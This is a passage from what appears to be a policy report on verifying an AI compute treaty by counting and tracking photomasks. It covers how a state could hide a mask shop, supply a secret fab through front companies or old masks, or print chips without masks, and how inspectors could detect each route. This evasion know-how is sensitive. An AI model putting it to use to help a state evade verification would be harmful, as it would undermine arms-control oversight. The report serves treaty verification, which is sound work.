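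Where inspectors do have to go inside, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model called managed access, in which the site shields its sensitive parts. The US State Department's outline of the convention's rules lists managed access alongside exit monitoring, or watching what leaves the site. The site's staff may cover equipment, switch off screens or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, but the staff must then try to settle the inspectors' concerns in some other way. Under guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the officers who escort inspectors are responsible both for protecting the plant's confidential information and for clearing up doubts that arise during the inspection.

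Managed access suits masks because the number and the pattern are on different parts of the plate, so a cover with a window could hide the pattern and leave the number visible. The features on an advanced mask are too small to read with the naked eye, so a ban on bringing in cameras or magnifiers would protect most of the detail. The shop's own machines would do any close inspection and give only a pass or a fail.

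In a few cases, someone would need to look at the pattern. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), proposes comparing three-dimensional images built from the design data with images built from measurements taken in the fab, to find out whether anyone has swapped or added a mask. The comparison needs the full design, so it is better suited to a neutral laboratory that both governments accept than to visiting inspectors.

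Chipmakers may still object to inspectors being near their masks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that negotiators of nuclear agreements faced the same pressure to protect commercial and state secrets and to limit disruption. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Few governments currently take AI as seriously as nuclear weapons, but those that did could probably accept a plate count.

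### Cameras and seals in a clean room

A captive shop may run day and night, as Intel's does, so inspectors need either a night shift or cameras. Cameras are probably better for the shop because people shed far more dust than a sealed camera. Intel, for example, makes its masks in a Class 1 clean room, which allows only about one particle of half a micron or larger per cubic foot of air. One camera at each door that plates pass through would record most of the plate movements inspectors need to count. Each camera should point at the door, away from screens and open masks.

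Mask writers are sensitive to small temperature changes. KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment, sells a sensor that records temperatures inside them, partly so that shops can check that a machine is thermally stable before it writes a critical mask. A shop would therefore have good reason to refuse any device fixed to the writer. Inspectors could instead receive the writer's log through a one-way data link and leave the machine alone.

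Seals should cause little trouble if inspectors put them on things that seldom move, such as the store for spares. Around 2021, the IAEA had 24,800 seals in place on nuclear material, critical plant equipment and its own instruments. But a fab cannot wait for an inspector each time it opens a container of masks in daily use. Some states let plant operators apply the IAEA's electronic seals to items they ship, and mask shops could do the same. The seal would record when someone opened it, and inspectors could compare that time with the fab's receipt.

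Treaty proposals already include this kind of monitoring for data centers. Scher and colleagues want tamper-proof cameras and inspectors at declared data centers, and they note that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its visits. Scher and Thiergart think that, without waiting for new technology, inspectors could start counting chips in data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Monitoring a mask shop would be a smaller job. Ten thousand plates a year is about 27 a day, which a few inspectors could handle with cameras and barcode readers.

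### Masks made before the count began

None of these checks can account for masks that left the shop before monitoring started. On the first day, inspectors could list every mask in the shop and its fabs and put unused sets under seal. They could also ask for old logs and scrap records. But a shop writing 10,000 plates a year would have made 100,000 in a decade, and its own paperwork would be the only evidence that it destroyed a particular reject years ago. Old delivery records from blank suppliers would show how many plates came in, but not what became of them. A state that planned ahead could have put a set of masks aside before signing. How much this matters depends on how long the set would stay useful.

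The count also cannot find an undeclared mask shop. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA's earlier nuclear inspection system had the same weakness, concentrating on declared plants and repeatedly missing undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspections were under way, governments greatly strengthened the system.

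## What a hidden mask shop would need and how it could be found

A state could build an undeclared mask shop instead of diverting masks from its declared ones. Inspectors would then have to look for the shop itself, starting from what it needs: machines that few companies make, a very clean building, and people who have made masks before.

### The machines

Each step from writing the mask to fitting the pellicle needs its own equipment, and a shop making masks for a 7nm-class process without EUV would need almost all of it. Without an inspection machine, for example, the shop would learn that a mask was defective only when the fab's wafers failed, perhaps months later.

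Qingyi has published an itemised budget for its "high-end" chip-mask plant, which will make masks for 250nm to 65nm chips. *有关财务事项的说明* (2024), by Qingyi's accountants, lists 32 machines costing 450 million yuan, or about $62 million. The table shows their average prices, along with the makers and delivery times that mask companies and journalists report.

| Machine | Makers | Average price in Qingyi's plan | Delivery time |
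|---|---|---|---|
| Electron-beam writer, for critical layers | JEOL, NuFlare, IMS | 38 million yuan ($5 million), all writers | 12 to 18 months |
| Laser writer, for coarse layers | Mycronic, Heidelberg Instruments | included above | – |
| Developing, etching and cleaning machines | Applied Materials (etching) | 11 million yuan ($1.5 million) | – |
| Inspection machine | KLA | not listed separately | 12 months or longer |
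| Measuring machine | Zeiss | 16 million yuan ($2.2 million) | – |
| Repair machine | Zeiss | 34 million yuan ($4.7 million) | – |
| Pellicle-fitting machine | – | not listed separately | – |

These prices are lower limits, because machines for 7nm-class masks have to be more accurate than anything Qingyi needs at 65nm. Guanshi's *审核问询函的回复* (2026), a reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, gives a total cost of 1.93 billion yuan (about $270 million) for the Ningbo plant, which is aimed at 28nm. That is three times the cost of Qingyi's whole project.

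Qingyi wants 32 machines because it plans to make 25,120 masks a year. A hidden shop could manage with perhaps 12 to 15 and no spares: two writers, four or five machines for developing, etching and cleaning, and one or two each for inspection, measurement, repair and pellicles.

Almost all of the advanced machines would have to come from abroad. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US Congress, McGuire (2025) puts the American and allied share of the market for advanced mask-making tools at 100%. He had a reason to stress this dependence because he was arguing for tighter export controls, but his claim agrees with Guanshi's account of buying its main machines from the United States, Japan and Europe.

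### How much one writer could make

A hidden shop would need very little writing capacity. Suppose a mask set has 80 masks and the shop writes 88 plates to get 80 good ones. At 12 hours a plate, the set takes 1,056 hours. One writer running 7,000 hours a year, about 80% of the time, could make six or seven sets.

Published figures change the answer only slightly. AnandTech's highest estimate for a 7nm set made without EUV is 95 masks, and the industry's yield in 2019 was about 94%, so the shop would need to write about 101 plates to get a full set. Average electron-beam writing times around 2020 ranged up to 12 hours a plate. Those averages include easy plates as well as hard ones, so the table also has a case in which everything goes much worse.

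| Case | Good masks needed | Plates written | Hours per plate | Total hours | Sets a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 80 | 88 | 12 | 1,056 | 6.6 |
| Published mask count and yield | 95 | 101 | 12 | 1,212 | 5.8 |
| Half the plates fail and writing takes twice as long | 95 | 190 | 24 | 4,560 | 1.5 |
| Electron beam for 30 critical layers only | 30 | 32 | 12 | 384 | 18 |

The last case, in which a laser writes the coarse layers, is closest to how a mask shop would normally work. Qingyi expects each of its four writers to produce 6,280 plates a year, or about one an hour if they also run for 7,000 hours. At that rate, a laser writer would take three or four days to write the other 65 masks in the set.

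One electron-beam writer would therefore be enough even for an unskilled shop. If the shop needed two rounds of test masks before the final set, writing all three rounds would take only half a year at the published figures.

A verifier cannot ignore even one unregistered mask writer. A shop with only one writer stops when that machine breaks down. The operator would then have to call the manufacturer, use engineers who had learned to repair the machine themselves, or wait.

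### Space, power, people and money

Intel's new mask building in Santa Clara gives a reasonable upper estimate of the floor space a hidden mask shop would need, since it will make masks for Intel's most advanced processes. Tom's Hardware's *Intel expands production of photomasks in California* gives its size as 107,000 square feet, or 9,940 square metres. The City of Santa Clara's *Notice of Exemption*, the project's planning record, gives a slightly smaller total, with about 7,200 square metres for manufacturing and 2,300 for utilities.

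Qingyi's small merchant plant for chip masks will have 22,100 square metres of buildings, more than twice as much as Intel's, so its total area does not give a lower estimate of the space a mask shop needs. Part of the reason is that Qingyi's figure covers a whole site, whereas Intel is adding to a campus that already has offices and services. Qingyi's main workshop is 10,880 square metres, or 340 per machine. At that generous ratio, a shop with 15 machines would need about 5,000 square metres, less than a football pitch. A shop that did not plan to grow could be smaller still.

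A hidden mask shop would also use much less power than a large wafer fab, which commonly draws 100 megawatts or more. The City of Santa Clara's *Intel Central Utility Building Initial Study* (2024) describes a new utility building for an existing clean room on the same campus. It has three large chillers, one or more reserve cooling towers, and two diesel generators with a combined capacity of 5.6 megawatts. The generators' 3,000 gallons of fuel would cover the facility's full demand for more than a day. A gallon of diesel yields roughly 14 kilowatt-hours, so that demand is probably under 2 megawatts.

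A mask shop needs far fewer workers than a large wafer fab, which employs thousands. Guanshi's mask business employed 125 people at the end of 2025, including 72 in production, 28 technical staff and 8 in sales. A hidden shop would not need the sales staff. Photronics has about 1,908 employees and eleven plants, an average of 173 a plant including head office staff.

| | Mask shop | Large wafer fab |
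|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 5,000 to 10,000 square metres | often more than 100,000 square metres |
| Power | roughly 2 to 6 megawatts | 100 megawatts or more |
| Staff | 100 to 200 | thousands |
| Cost | $270 million for Guanshi's plant | around $20 billion at the leading edge |

A hidden fab could be much smaller than the one in the right-hand column and still make enough chips to break a treaty. If the fab cost $2 billion, a mask shop like Guanshi's would add more than a tenth to that, but it would still be a much smaller project than the fab.

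### Whether it would fit inside a fab

A mask shop could very probably fit inside the fab it served. The fab would already have clean rooms, purified water, chemical storage, cooling and backup power, and a mask shop would increase the demand for most of these by a few percent. It would need a separate area protected from vibration and stray magnetic fields, which disturb electron-beam writers. The fab's builders would know how to provide one because its own exposure machines are also sensitive.

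Intel's campus shows that mask making does not need a distinctive building. Its main buildings include two from the early 1970s that contain both offices and fabs, according to Architectural Resources Group's *Historic Resource Technical Report*.

A state hiding a fab would have a reason to make its masks in the same building, because it would then have only one site to conceal. Verifiers should also consider that a secret mask shop might be inside a declared fab. Inspectors visiting any fab could ask to see every room large enough to hold a mask writer, which looks very different from the machines that process wafers, and compare the machines there with the fab's equipment list.

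### Searching by machine sales and repairs

A search for a hidden mask shop should begin with its machines, because they are the purchases most specific to mask making and ordering them is often the first sign of a project. Guanshi broke ground in October 2023 and received its first electron-beam writer in July 2024. If delivery took the usual 12 to 18 months, Guanshi ordered the writer between January and July 2023, before there was a building site to photograph.

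An inspectorate could ask JEOL, NuFlare, IMS and the makers of inspection and repair machines for the serial number, buyer and location of every machine they have sold. There are few enough advanced mask writers in the world to account for each one. IMS belongs to Intel, which according to Tom's Hardware is the only chipmaker that builds its own mask writers. Sales records could omit machines that stay within the group, so the inspectorate should also ask toolmakers for production records.

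A sales record shows who bought a machine but not where it is now. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how easily Chinese chipmakers could get around US controls that apply to particular fabs. A company could have a machine delivered to a warehouse and move it later. At SMIC, an overhead track carries wafers between a fab under US restrictions and a neighbouring fab that could import equipment more freely. Mask writers could be moved in the same way, so someone has to inspect each one in person from time to time.

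The manufacturers' engineers already visit mask shops to repair and adjust equipment. A treaty could require them to report each machine's serial number and location at every visit, and to report any machine that has moved or whose owner has stopped asking for service. An owner who stopped asking might have retired the machine, but inspectors could ask to see it.

Export controls can reduce this source of information. McGuire reports that American companies ended all support at China's advanced fabs after the US government restricted it, while allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei sites in November 2025. He wanted the allied companies to leave too, because their help keeps the fabs running. If they left, verifiers would also lose some of the few outsiders who see the equipment. A treaty could offer service in exchange for access, which would give a state a reason to keep its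 mask writers on the register.

Sales records also miss machines that the buyer's own country makes. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 14% of all chipmaking equipment sold in China, and McGuire estimated that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing finer than 90nm chips. But according to a South Korean report, one fab linked to Huawei uses only equipment from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

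For masks, the evidence suggests that gaps in coverage would appear first for coarse layers. A Chinese manufacturer of direct-writing machines, which draw patterns straight onto a surface, says in its draft Hong Kong prospectus (2026) that it is one of three domestic companies whose products cover mask making. According to the prospectus's industry overview, such machines mainly serve lines between 100 nanometres and 50 micrometres wide. A register would have to include domestic toolmakers from the start, while their machines are still less capable, and inspectors would need access to their factories.

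The other gap is machines bought before the register existed. Toolmakers can list their old deliveries, and inspectors can ask what became of each machine, although some owners will have closed or sold their equipment.

Purchases of supplies are a weaker signal. A shop writing one or two mask sets a year needs only a few hundred mask blanks, including those for tests, which is a very small order for a supplier. A first order from an unfamiliar customer for the type of blank that critical layers need would still be worth asking about, especially if the customer had recently bought a mask writer.

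### Tenders, registers and permits

Legitimate mask shops leave a good deal of paperwork. For its chip-mask plant, Qingyi budgeted 15 million yuan for land, 4.8 million for surveys and design, 286,000 for environmental consultants, and 100,000 for an agent to run tenders. A land office, a design institute, an environmental authority and the bidders would all have learned something about the project.

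Tenders are the most informative of these when they name the equipment, because a buyer requesting a mask repair machine almost certainly plans to make masks. Several of the Chinese chipmakers linked to Huawei belong to local governments, and state-owned buyers often have to invite bids publicly, though a secret project would presumably be allowed not to. A verifier should therefore treat a tender as a strong lead, but shouldn't take the lack of one as evidence that no hidden mask shop exists.

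Company registers show owners, directors and name changes, but they are a poor guide to what a company does. Guanshi made display components and adhesive materials before it entered the mask business, so a search limited to chip companies would have missed it. Its announcements to investors revealed the project, but an unlisted company would not have to make such announcements.

Land and building disputes sometimes reveal information the owner wanted to keep private. In July 2026 Longtu told investors that a construction company had sued it and its Zhuhai subsidiary for 17.9 million yuan over the final bill for building work. The notice names the builder and the court. An inspector who found such a case involving an unfamiliar company could ask the builder whether the work included a clean room, which a contractor would remember.

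Intel's plans for a new building in Santa Clara became public before construction began. *Intel grows in Santa Clara with planned manufacturing, utility buildings* (The Real Deal, 2025) reported its size and location from local planning news. The city's notice lists clean rooms, chillers, cooling towers and emergency generators, but it calls the project a "semiconductor manufacturing/fabrication facility" and never uses the word "mask". The longer environmental study says the existing clean room makes "microchips and other materials". Intel advertises its mask business, so nobody was hiding it, but the city had no reason to distinguish a mask shop from any other clean factory in the permit.

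Environmental and energy filings can therefore help find clean rooms, but a second source is needed to identify what happens inside them. The filings may also reveal changes at a site. For example, if a company that had declared a packaging plant applied to install much tighter vibration and temperature controls, an inspector could reasonably ask why.

### People

Tracking recruitment may be the best way to find a shop that has hidden its purchases, because few people have built a mask shop before. Guanshi, for example, got its know-how from a small group it hired from elsewhere. Of its 125 staff, 80 are 30 or under and only five are over 50.

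One of its vice-presidents has more than 35 years' experience of making masks in wafer fabs and has helped to set up five mask shops, including those of TSMC and SMIC. The head of its process department has also helped to set up five, four of them the same. Analysts could follow careers like these through company filings, conference papers, patents and professional networks. Guanshi's subsidiary has also applied for patents on removing a pellicle and on measuring the glue that holds it. Because a company that doesn't make masks would have little use for either, similar applications from a company with no declared mask business could point to a hidden shop.

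Tracking careers works best on people who want to be visible. Someone whom a government moves to a secret project may stop publishing, and an experienced engineer who drops out of sight may simply have retired. The absence matters more if several colleagues disappear at about the same time. Inspectors would need to avoid treating everyone with a mask-making background as a suspect, because that could discourage the people most able to warn them. They would probably learn more from a protected way to report a secret shop, such as the whistleblower rules in the draft treaty, than from tracking careers.

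### Satellite images

Satellite images can show when construction started, how large a building is, and what equipment stands outside it. Intel's clean-room utility building is 45 feet high, including a 20-foot wall that screens rooftop equipment from the street but does not hide the cooling towers from above.

However, data centers, drug factories and wafer fabs have similar cooling towers, and a mask shop inside an existing fab might change nothing visible in satellite images. The images are most useful for checking leads from other sources. If sales records place a mask writer at an address, an analyst can use images to check whether the building has enough cooling and power for a clean room and whether construction took place at about the right time.

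### How the Huawei-linked fabs came to light

China's Huawei-linked chip fabs are the best recent test of these methods. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that Huawei and a Shenzhen government investment company had put money into PXW, PST and SwaySure. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues used this and other reporting to map how the companies in the network were related. They compared the map with satellite images and found new fabs next to or across the street from ones already under US restrictions. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

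In *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, a 2025 article based largely on South Korean reporting, Tsai and Li counted 11 fabs belonging to seven companies. Including research centres, there could be as many as 20 sites. None of the companies publicly acknowledges a link to Huawei, and PST had changed its name. Much of the evidence for the link was talk among industry insiders and factory workers. Some details were uncertain. For example, the *Financial Times* had identified one site as Huawei's, but sources told the South Korean press that it probably belonged to SwaySure.

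Neither account names a mask shop, but Guanshi's filing mentions one in passing. The vice-president and the head of the process department both list a mask shop at SiEn, a Qingdao chipmaker, among those they helped set up. SiEn is one of the seven companies on Tsai and Li's list.

This lead is limited because Guanshi does not say which nodes the SiEn shop covers or whether it serves other companies. SiEn is said to specialise in chips for connected household and industrial devices, most of which need only coarse masks, but Tsai and Li list it among companies whose fabs are reportedly capable of processes finer than 7nm. A verifier trying to learn who makes masks for the Shenzhen fabs should ask about SiEn as well as SMIC.

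The fabs were conspicuous for reasons that would not apply to a mask shop. They were legally registered companies that hid who controlled them, and such companies are much easier to discover than a site that does not officially exist. They also spent billions of dollars abroad. Guanshi's entire plant cost less than 4% of the network's estimated foreign equipment spending in 2024, so spending on a shop of that size could go unnoticed in the total. Two detailed investigations of the network missed a mask shop mentioned on a manager's CV, which suggests that nobody was looking for one. A verifier with a list of mask writers and their buyers would have known much better what to look for.

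### The precedent of Iran's centrifuge workshops

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, they concentrate on uranium and plutonium partly because these materials are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. But parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium give off no radiation before they are used, so a country could make them in an ordinary-looking workshop and install them at a secret plant.

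The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, covered this stage of production. It concentrated on two hard-to-make centrifuge parts: the rotor tube, which spins at very high speed, and the bellows, which join sections of the rotor. Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory and report every change to it. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also had to declare where it made them and which machines it used, and let the agency monitor those machines continuously. These measures were to last 20 years.

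Mask writers are comparable to the metal-forming machines Iran used to make centrifuge rotor tubes. In both cases, the machines are easier to watch than every workshop in the country, but they also have legitimate uses. Iran's machines could make missile parts, so inspectors had to check what each machine was making as well as where it was. The 2015 nuclear deal also required Iran to seek approval for sensitive imports through a procurement channel, so an unapproved purchase would have been a violation even if the buyer had an innocent explanation. A mask treaty could apply the same rule to mask writers.

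The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. Iran ended the extra monitoring in 2021 and had the IAEA's cameras removed in 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many rotors and bellows Iran had made. Even if inspectors returned, they could not reconstruct the missing period from an inventory that Iran supplied.

For masks, a similar gap would be at least as serious, because a mask writer could make a complete set in about two months. The treaty should require a state to let inspectors seal its writers if monitoring is interrupted, and to accept a presumption that any unsealed writer has been in use. These measures could not recover the lost information, but they would limit the number of writers whose use was uncertain.

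Nuclear inspections have a fairly encouraging record of finding undeclared sites. Inspectors usually receive a tip from a national intelligence agency, compare it with their own information and then visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failures in the strongest version of this system, which makes it politically much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. But it also finds only a few known attempts at serious violations, so the system has rarely been tested.

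### False alarms

Most unfamiliar mask shops will have legitimate purposes. Guanshi cites forecasts that China's market for semiconductor masks would be worth 18.7 billion yuan in 2025, with only 10 billion of that for making wafers and the rest for chip packaging and other devices. Photronics lists more uses, including tiny mechanical sensors, optical parts for virtual-reality headsets and chips that carry signals as light.

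Display masks are the easiest to mistake for something more worrying, at least on paper. Qingyi is planning a display-mask plant alongside its chip-mask plant, and the display plant would look like the more important target by most outside measures:

| Qingyi's planned plants | Chip masks, 250nm to 65nm | Display masks |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 22,100 square metres | 46,374 square metres |
| Machines | 32 | 22 |
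| Average price of a writer | 38 million yuan | 61 million yuan |
| Masks a year | 25,120 | 2,665 |

A satellite analyst would notice a display mask plant before a chip mask shop, and financial records would show that its mask writers cost more. But the display plant makes a few thousand large plates, some more than a metre across, on equipment built for that size. A mask writer's model number would normally be enough to tell the two kinds of plant apart without a visit. If it were not, an inspector could look at the plates.

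University and research workshops are harder to rule out by model number, since some have electron-beam writers that can draw very fine lines. But they seldom have the rest of a production line. Without machines for inspecting or repairing masks, a workshop could make test pieces but would struggle to produce a usable set for a 7nm-class chip. The inspectorate could ask universities to declare their writers and what they use them for, then check a few each year. It should also visit any university that buys mask inspection and repair machines.

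Direct-writing machines would cause the most false alarms if the inspectorate treated every sale as suspicious, because manufacturers sell them for circuit boards, chip packaging and display panels as well as masks. The register should include only machines accurate enough for masks at 28nm or below, and that threshold should be reviewed as the machines improve.

The construction of legitimate mask shops makes a hidden one harder to spot. Besides the plants of Guanshi, Longtu and Qingyi, an Anhui company partly owned by the foundry Nexchip began work on a 12 billion yuan mask project in October 2025. A mask writer ordered for one of these plants could end up somewhere else, so inspectors should see each machine after it is installed, even when the buyer is well known.

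An inspectorate that used challenge inspections on display factories would soon exhaust the draft treaty's yearly quota. Before using one, it should ask the toolmaker which model it delivered, ask the owner for a list of customers and a few recent orders, and propose a short voluntary visit. A shop with real customers could answer within days. A refusal would not prove anything, but the inspectorate could then ask why a shop exists with one advanced writer, a full set of inspection and repair machines, and no customers.

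## Whether a hidden fab must build its own mask shop

A state with a hidden fab might find every existing source of masks too risky and decide to make its own. Verifiers would then have two secret sites to look for instead of one. The full argument has six steps:

1. A hidden fab needs masks.
2. If it bought them from a merchant, the merchant's records would reveal it.
3. If it got them from a declared captive shop, a count of the shop's plates would reveal it.
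4. The fab therefore has to make its own masks.
5. The shop that makes them is a second secret facility.
6. Two secret facilities are easier to find than one.

Nuclear analysts reason similarly. After the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, wrote that Iran might have to build a new uranium conversion plant or use an undeclared one, which "would compound the risk of detection".

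A hidden fab must make its own masks only if it has no other way to get them. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues sort a state's routes to nuclear weapons material into four kinds: diverting it from a declared plant, misusing a declared plant, importing it secretly, and processing it in a clandestine plant. A hidden fab has the same four routes to masks. It could also use masks made before the agreement, or print its chips without masks.

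The argument does not apply to a declared fab that makes more chips than it reports, because that fab can use its ordinary masks. For such cases, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests measuring output with instruments on the machines and continuously monitoring what leaves the site.

### Printing without masks

An electron beam can draw a pattern straight onto a wafer, much as it draws one on a mask. According to de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, the obstacle to making chips this way was always speed rather than resolution, because the beam has to draw every copy of the chip on every wafer.

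Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company, designed a machine with many parallel beams to pattern about one wafer an hour at nodes down to 28nm, and a French research laboratory installed a prototype. Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner estimated that throughput would have to rise more than a thousandfold to reach the industry's target of 100 wafers an hour, which implies a starting speed of less than one wafer in ten hours. The table compares these speeds with that of a DUV machine that uses masks, assuming 80 exposures per wafer, 7,000 working hours a year, and about 60 chips the size of an Nvidia H100 per wafer.

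| Method | Wafers an hour, one layer each | Finished wafers a year | Large chips a year, before defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV machine with masks | 300 | 26,000 | 1.6 million |
| Mapper's design | about 1 | about 90 | about 5,000 |
| Starting point implied by Platzgummer and colleagues | under 0.1 | under 9 | about 500 at most |

Such speeds would be too slow for any commercial chipmaker, but a treaty violator needs far fewer chips. By the draft treaty's calculations, a thousand H100s would reach its training limit in about twelve days. A 28nm chip might do only a tenth of an H100's work, so if half of the 5,000 chips in the second row worked, they would equal about 250 H100s and reach the limit in about seven weeks.

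Speed alone therefore does not rule out mask-free production, but it is unlikely for other reasons. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, which is hard when the beam takes an hour to cross the wafer, and no chipmaker has publicly reported making advanced processors entirely this way. The machines now on sale are meant for other uses. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* describes a machine from the American company Multibeam that has up to 18 small electron-beam columns, can draw features of 30nm or finer, and is ten times as productive as a single-beam machine. It is intended for chip packaging, photonics and quantum computing, and a Taiwanese university will receive one in 2027. Emanuel, Choi and colleagues present another multi-beam machine for prototypes and low-volume production.

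A fab that avoided masks would need an electron-beam machine that writes patterns directly on wafers instead of one that writes masks. These machines suit low-volume production, which a hidden fab might want, so verifiers should watch them while there are still few. The register of mask writers should cover any electron-beam machine accurate enough for 28nm patterns, whatever its advertised use. Inspectors should ask owners which layers they write directly, since a fab could use a beam for the critical layers and ordinary masks for the rest.

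*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends a register of critical inputs to chip production, and its suggested list includes EUV masks, blanks and pellicles. A hidden fab would probably have no EUV machine, so it would need none of these. The list is open to additions, and DUV masks for advanced chips should be added.

### Buying through a front

The claim that a merchant would reveal a hidden fab assumes that the merchant, or someone checking its records, would recognise a false customer. The best-known recent case in the chip industry suggests they might not. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Huawei was under US export restrictions, but Sophgo was not. Sophgo denied ever doing business with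 Huawei, directly or indirectly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that Huawei obtained as many as two million chips through shell companies.

TSMC had strong legal reasons to avoid supplying Huawei, but it did not notice in time that a front company was ordering chips for Huawei. The front company only had to look like an ordinary chip designer, and no second party had to confirm where the chips were going. In a mask audit, however, auditors would ask the declared fab named on the order to confirm it, so a front company would need help from someone there.

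The case is a stronger warning about late detection. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, exposed the scheme by examining a finished processor, after Huawei already had its chips. A hidden fab needs only one delivery of masks, so the inspectorate has to match each order before the merchant ships the whole set.

Teardowns would still be worth doing, because an AI chip that analysts could not match to any declared fab would be good evidence of a hidden one, wherever its masks came from. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that in October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC processors and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in a later Huawei AI chip.

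### Secret supply from a declared shop

Whether a declared captive shop could secretly supply a hidden fab depends on who counts its plates. Outside inspectors who tracked every plate would probably notice a missing mask set, but a state's own officials could falsify the records. The claim that a hidden fab must build its own mask shop is therefore weakest for a state that controls both a capable shop and the fabs around it, as China does.

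Listner and colleagues estimate that nuclear inspectors have a 10% chance of missing a violation in a declared facility when every safeguard is in place. Counting plates should be easier than measuring plutonium, so a mature mask inspectorate might do as well. A new one would have no track record, so it would be safer to assume at first that it would miss half of plate diversions.

### Masks made before the agreement

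Masks that left a shop before inspectors arrived would stay useful for longer than the pace of the chip industry suggests. AI chips normally go out of date in a few years because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year, so a five-year-old design would use around ten times as much power as a new one for the same work. This would ruin a company that had to compete on price. But the draft treaty's training limit is a fixed number of operations, and chips of an old design would reach it as quickly as when the design was new.

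For a violator relying on a stock of old masks, matching the manufacturing process is a bigger problem than the age of the design. The hidden fab would have to reproduce the process the masks were drawn for, and engineers starting up a new fab usually need some masks redrawn. Without another source of masks, the violator would have to accept more defective chips, or stop production if it lost a critical mask.

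An old mask set would therefore be most useful to a state that built its hidden fab as a close copy of a declared one. Inspectors could check exposure machine sellers' records for signs of this, such as a second order for the same models with no declared fab to receive them. They could also require every chipmaker to list the advanced mask sets it made in the five years before the agreement, and compare the list with the records of merchant mask makers and blank suppliers.

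### A second site or a second set of purchases

A state could put its mask shop inside the fab, so there would be no second facility. But the shop would still need mask blanks and machines that a wafer fab doesn't ordinarily use, and the state would have to order these from several foreign companies. It would also need engineers who had made masks before, and they would have to leave other jobs.

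Several ways of finding a mask shop work equally well wherever it is:

| Evidence | Separate shop | Shop inside the fab |
|---|---|---|
| Records from makers of mask writers, inspection and repair machines | yes | yes |
| First orders of blanks for critical layers | yes | yes |
| Movements of experienced mask engineers | yes | yes |
| Reports from staff | yes | yes |
| Land, building and energy records | yes | only the fab's |
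| Satellite images of a new or altered building | yes | only the fab's |
| Shipments of masks between sites | yes | no |

Scher and Thiergart propose two measures that suit the first three rows. Intelligence agencies could track a covert project's spending on materials and parts, and states could confirm that the hundreds to thousands of people with expertise in frontier AI, chip design or chipmaking are not working on secret projects. Mask engineers would be a small part of that group, so checking on them would take less work.

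Putting the mask shop on a separate site would probably give the verifier only a little more to find. Fordow, the underground enrichment plant that Iran built in secret, needs about 3,000 square metres for its roughly 3,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch. A separate mask shop might need 5,000, which is still a small industrial building. Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) point out in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that such plants give off weak physical signals, and that ruling out undeclared sites is inherently difficult because it means proving a negative.

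Verifiers are therefore more likely to detect a secret mask shop through a second set of purchases and specialists than through a second building. If the shop were inside a declared fab, inspectors could also compare the rooms with the building's declared design, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends for finding secret rooms in fabs.

### What a second chance of detection adds

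Suppose the verifier has a 0.6 chance of finding the hidden fab and an independent 0.3 chance of finding a separate mask shop. The chance of missing both is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of finding at least one is 0.72. If only one hidden fab in four has a separate shop, and the others get their masks in ways the verifier cannot detect, the average chance of detection falls to 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.63.

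These probabilities are illustrative. Listner and colleagues multiply the chances of non-detection in the same way, but they offer no validated figure for undeclared facilities. One of their four suggestions is to assume that inspectors perform as well at undeclared facilities as at declared ones, and they admit that nobody could really validate the result.

With these figures, the separate shop adds at most 12 percentage points to the chance of detection. It would add more if the fab were harder to find, and only three points if the chance of finding the fab were 0.9. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that fabs able to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build secretly today. They expect this to change as dangerous AI needs less computing power, since smaller fabs would then be enough. Evidence from masks would also become more valuable.

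Iran Watch treats the risk of detection as depending on how conspicuous an activity is and how long it lasts, because each day brings some chance of a leak or a mistake. If a verifier has a 30% chance of finding the mask shop within three years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance is about 11% per year and 45% over five years. Getting the machines takes far longer than writing a mask set with them, so most of the verifier's time to find the shop would come before the first set was ready. If inspectors found the shop after that, the fab could keep printing with the finished masks.

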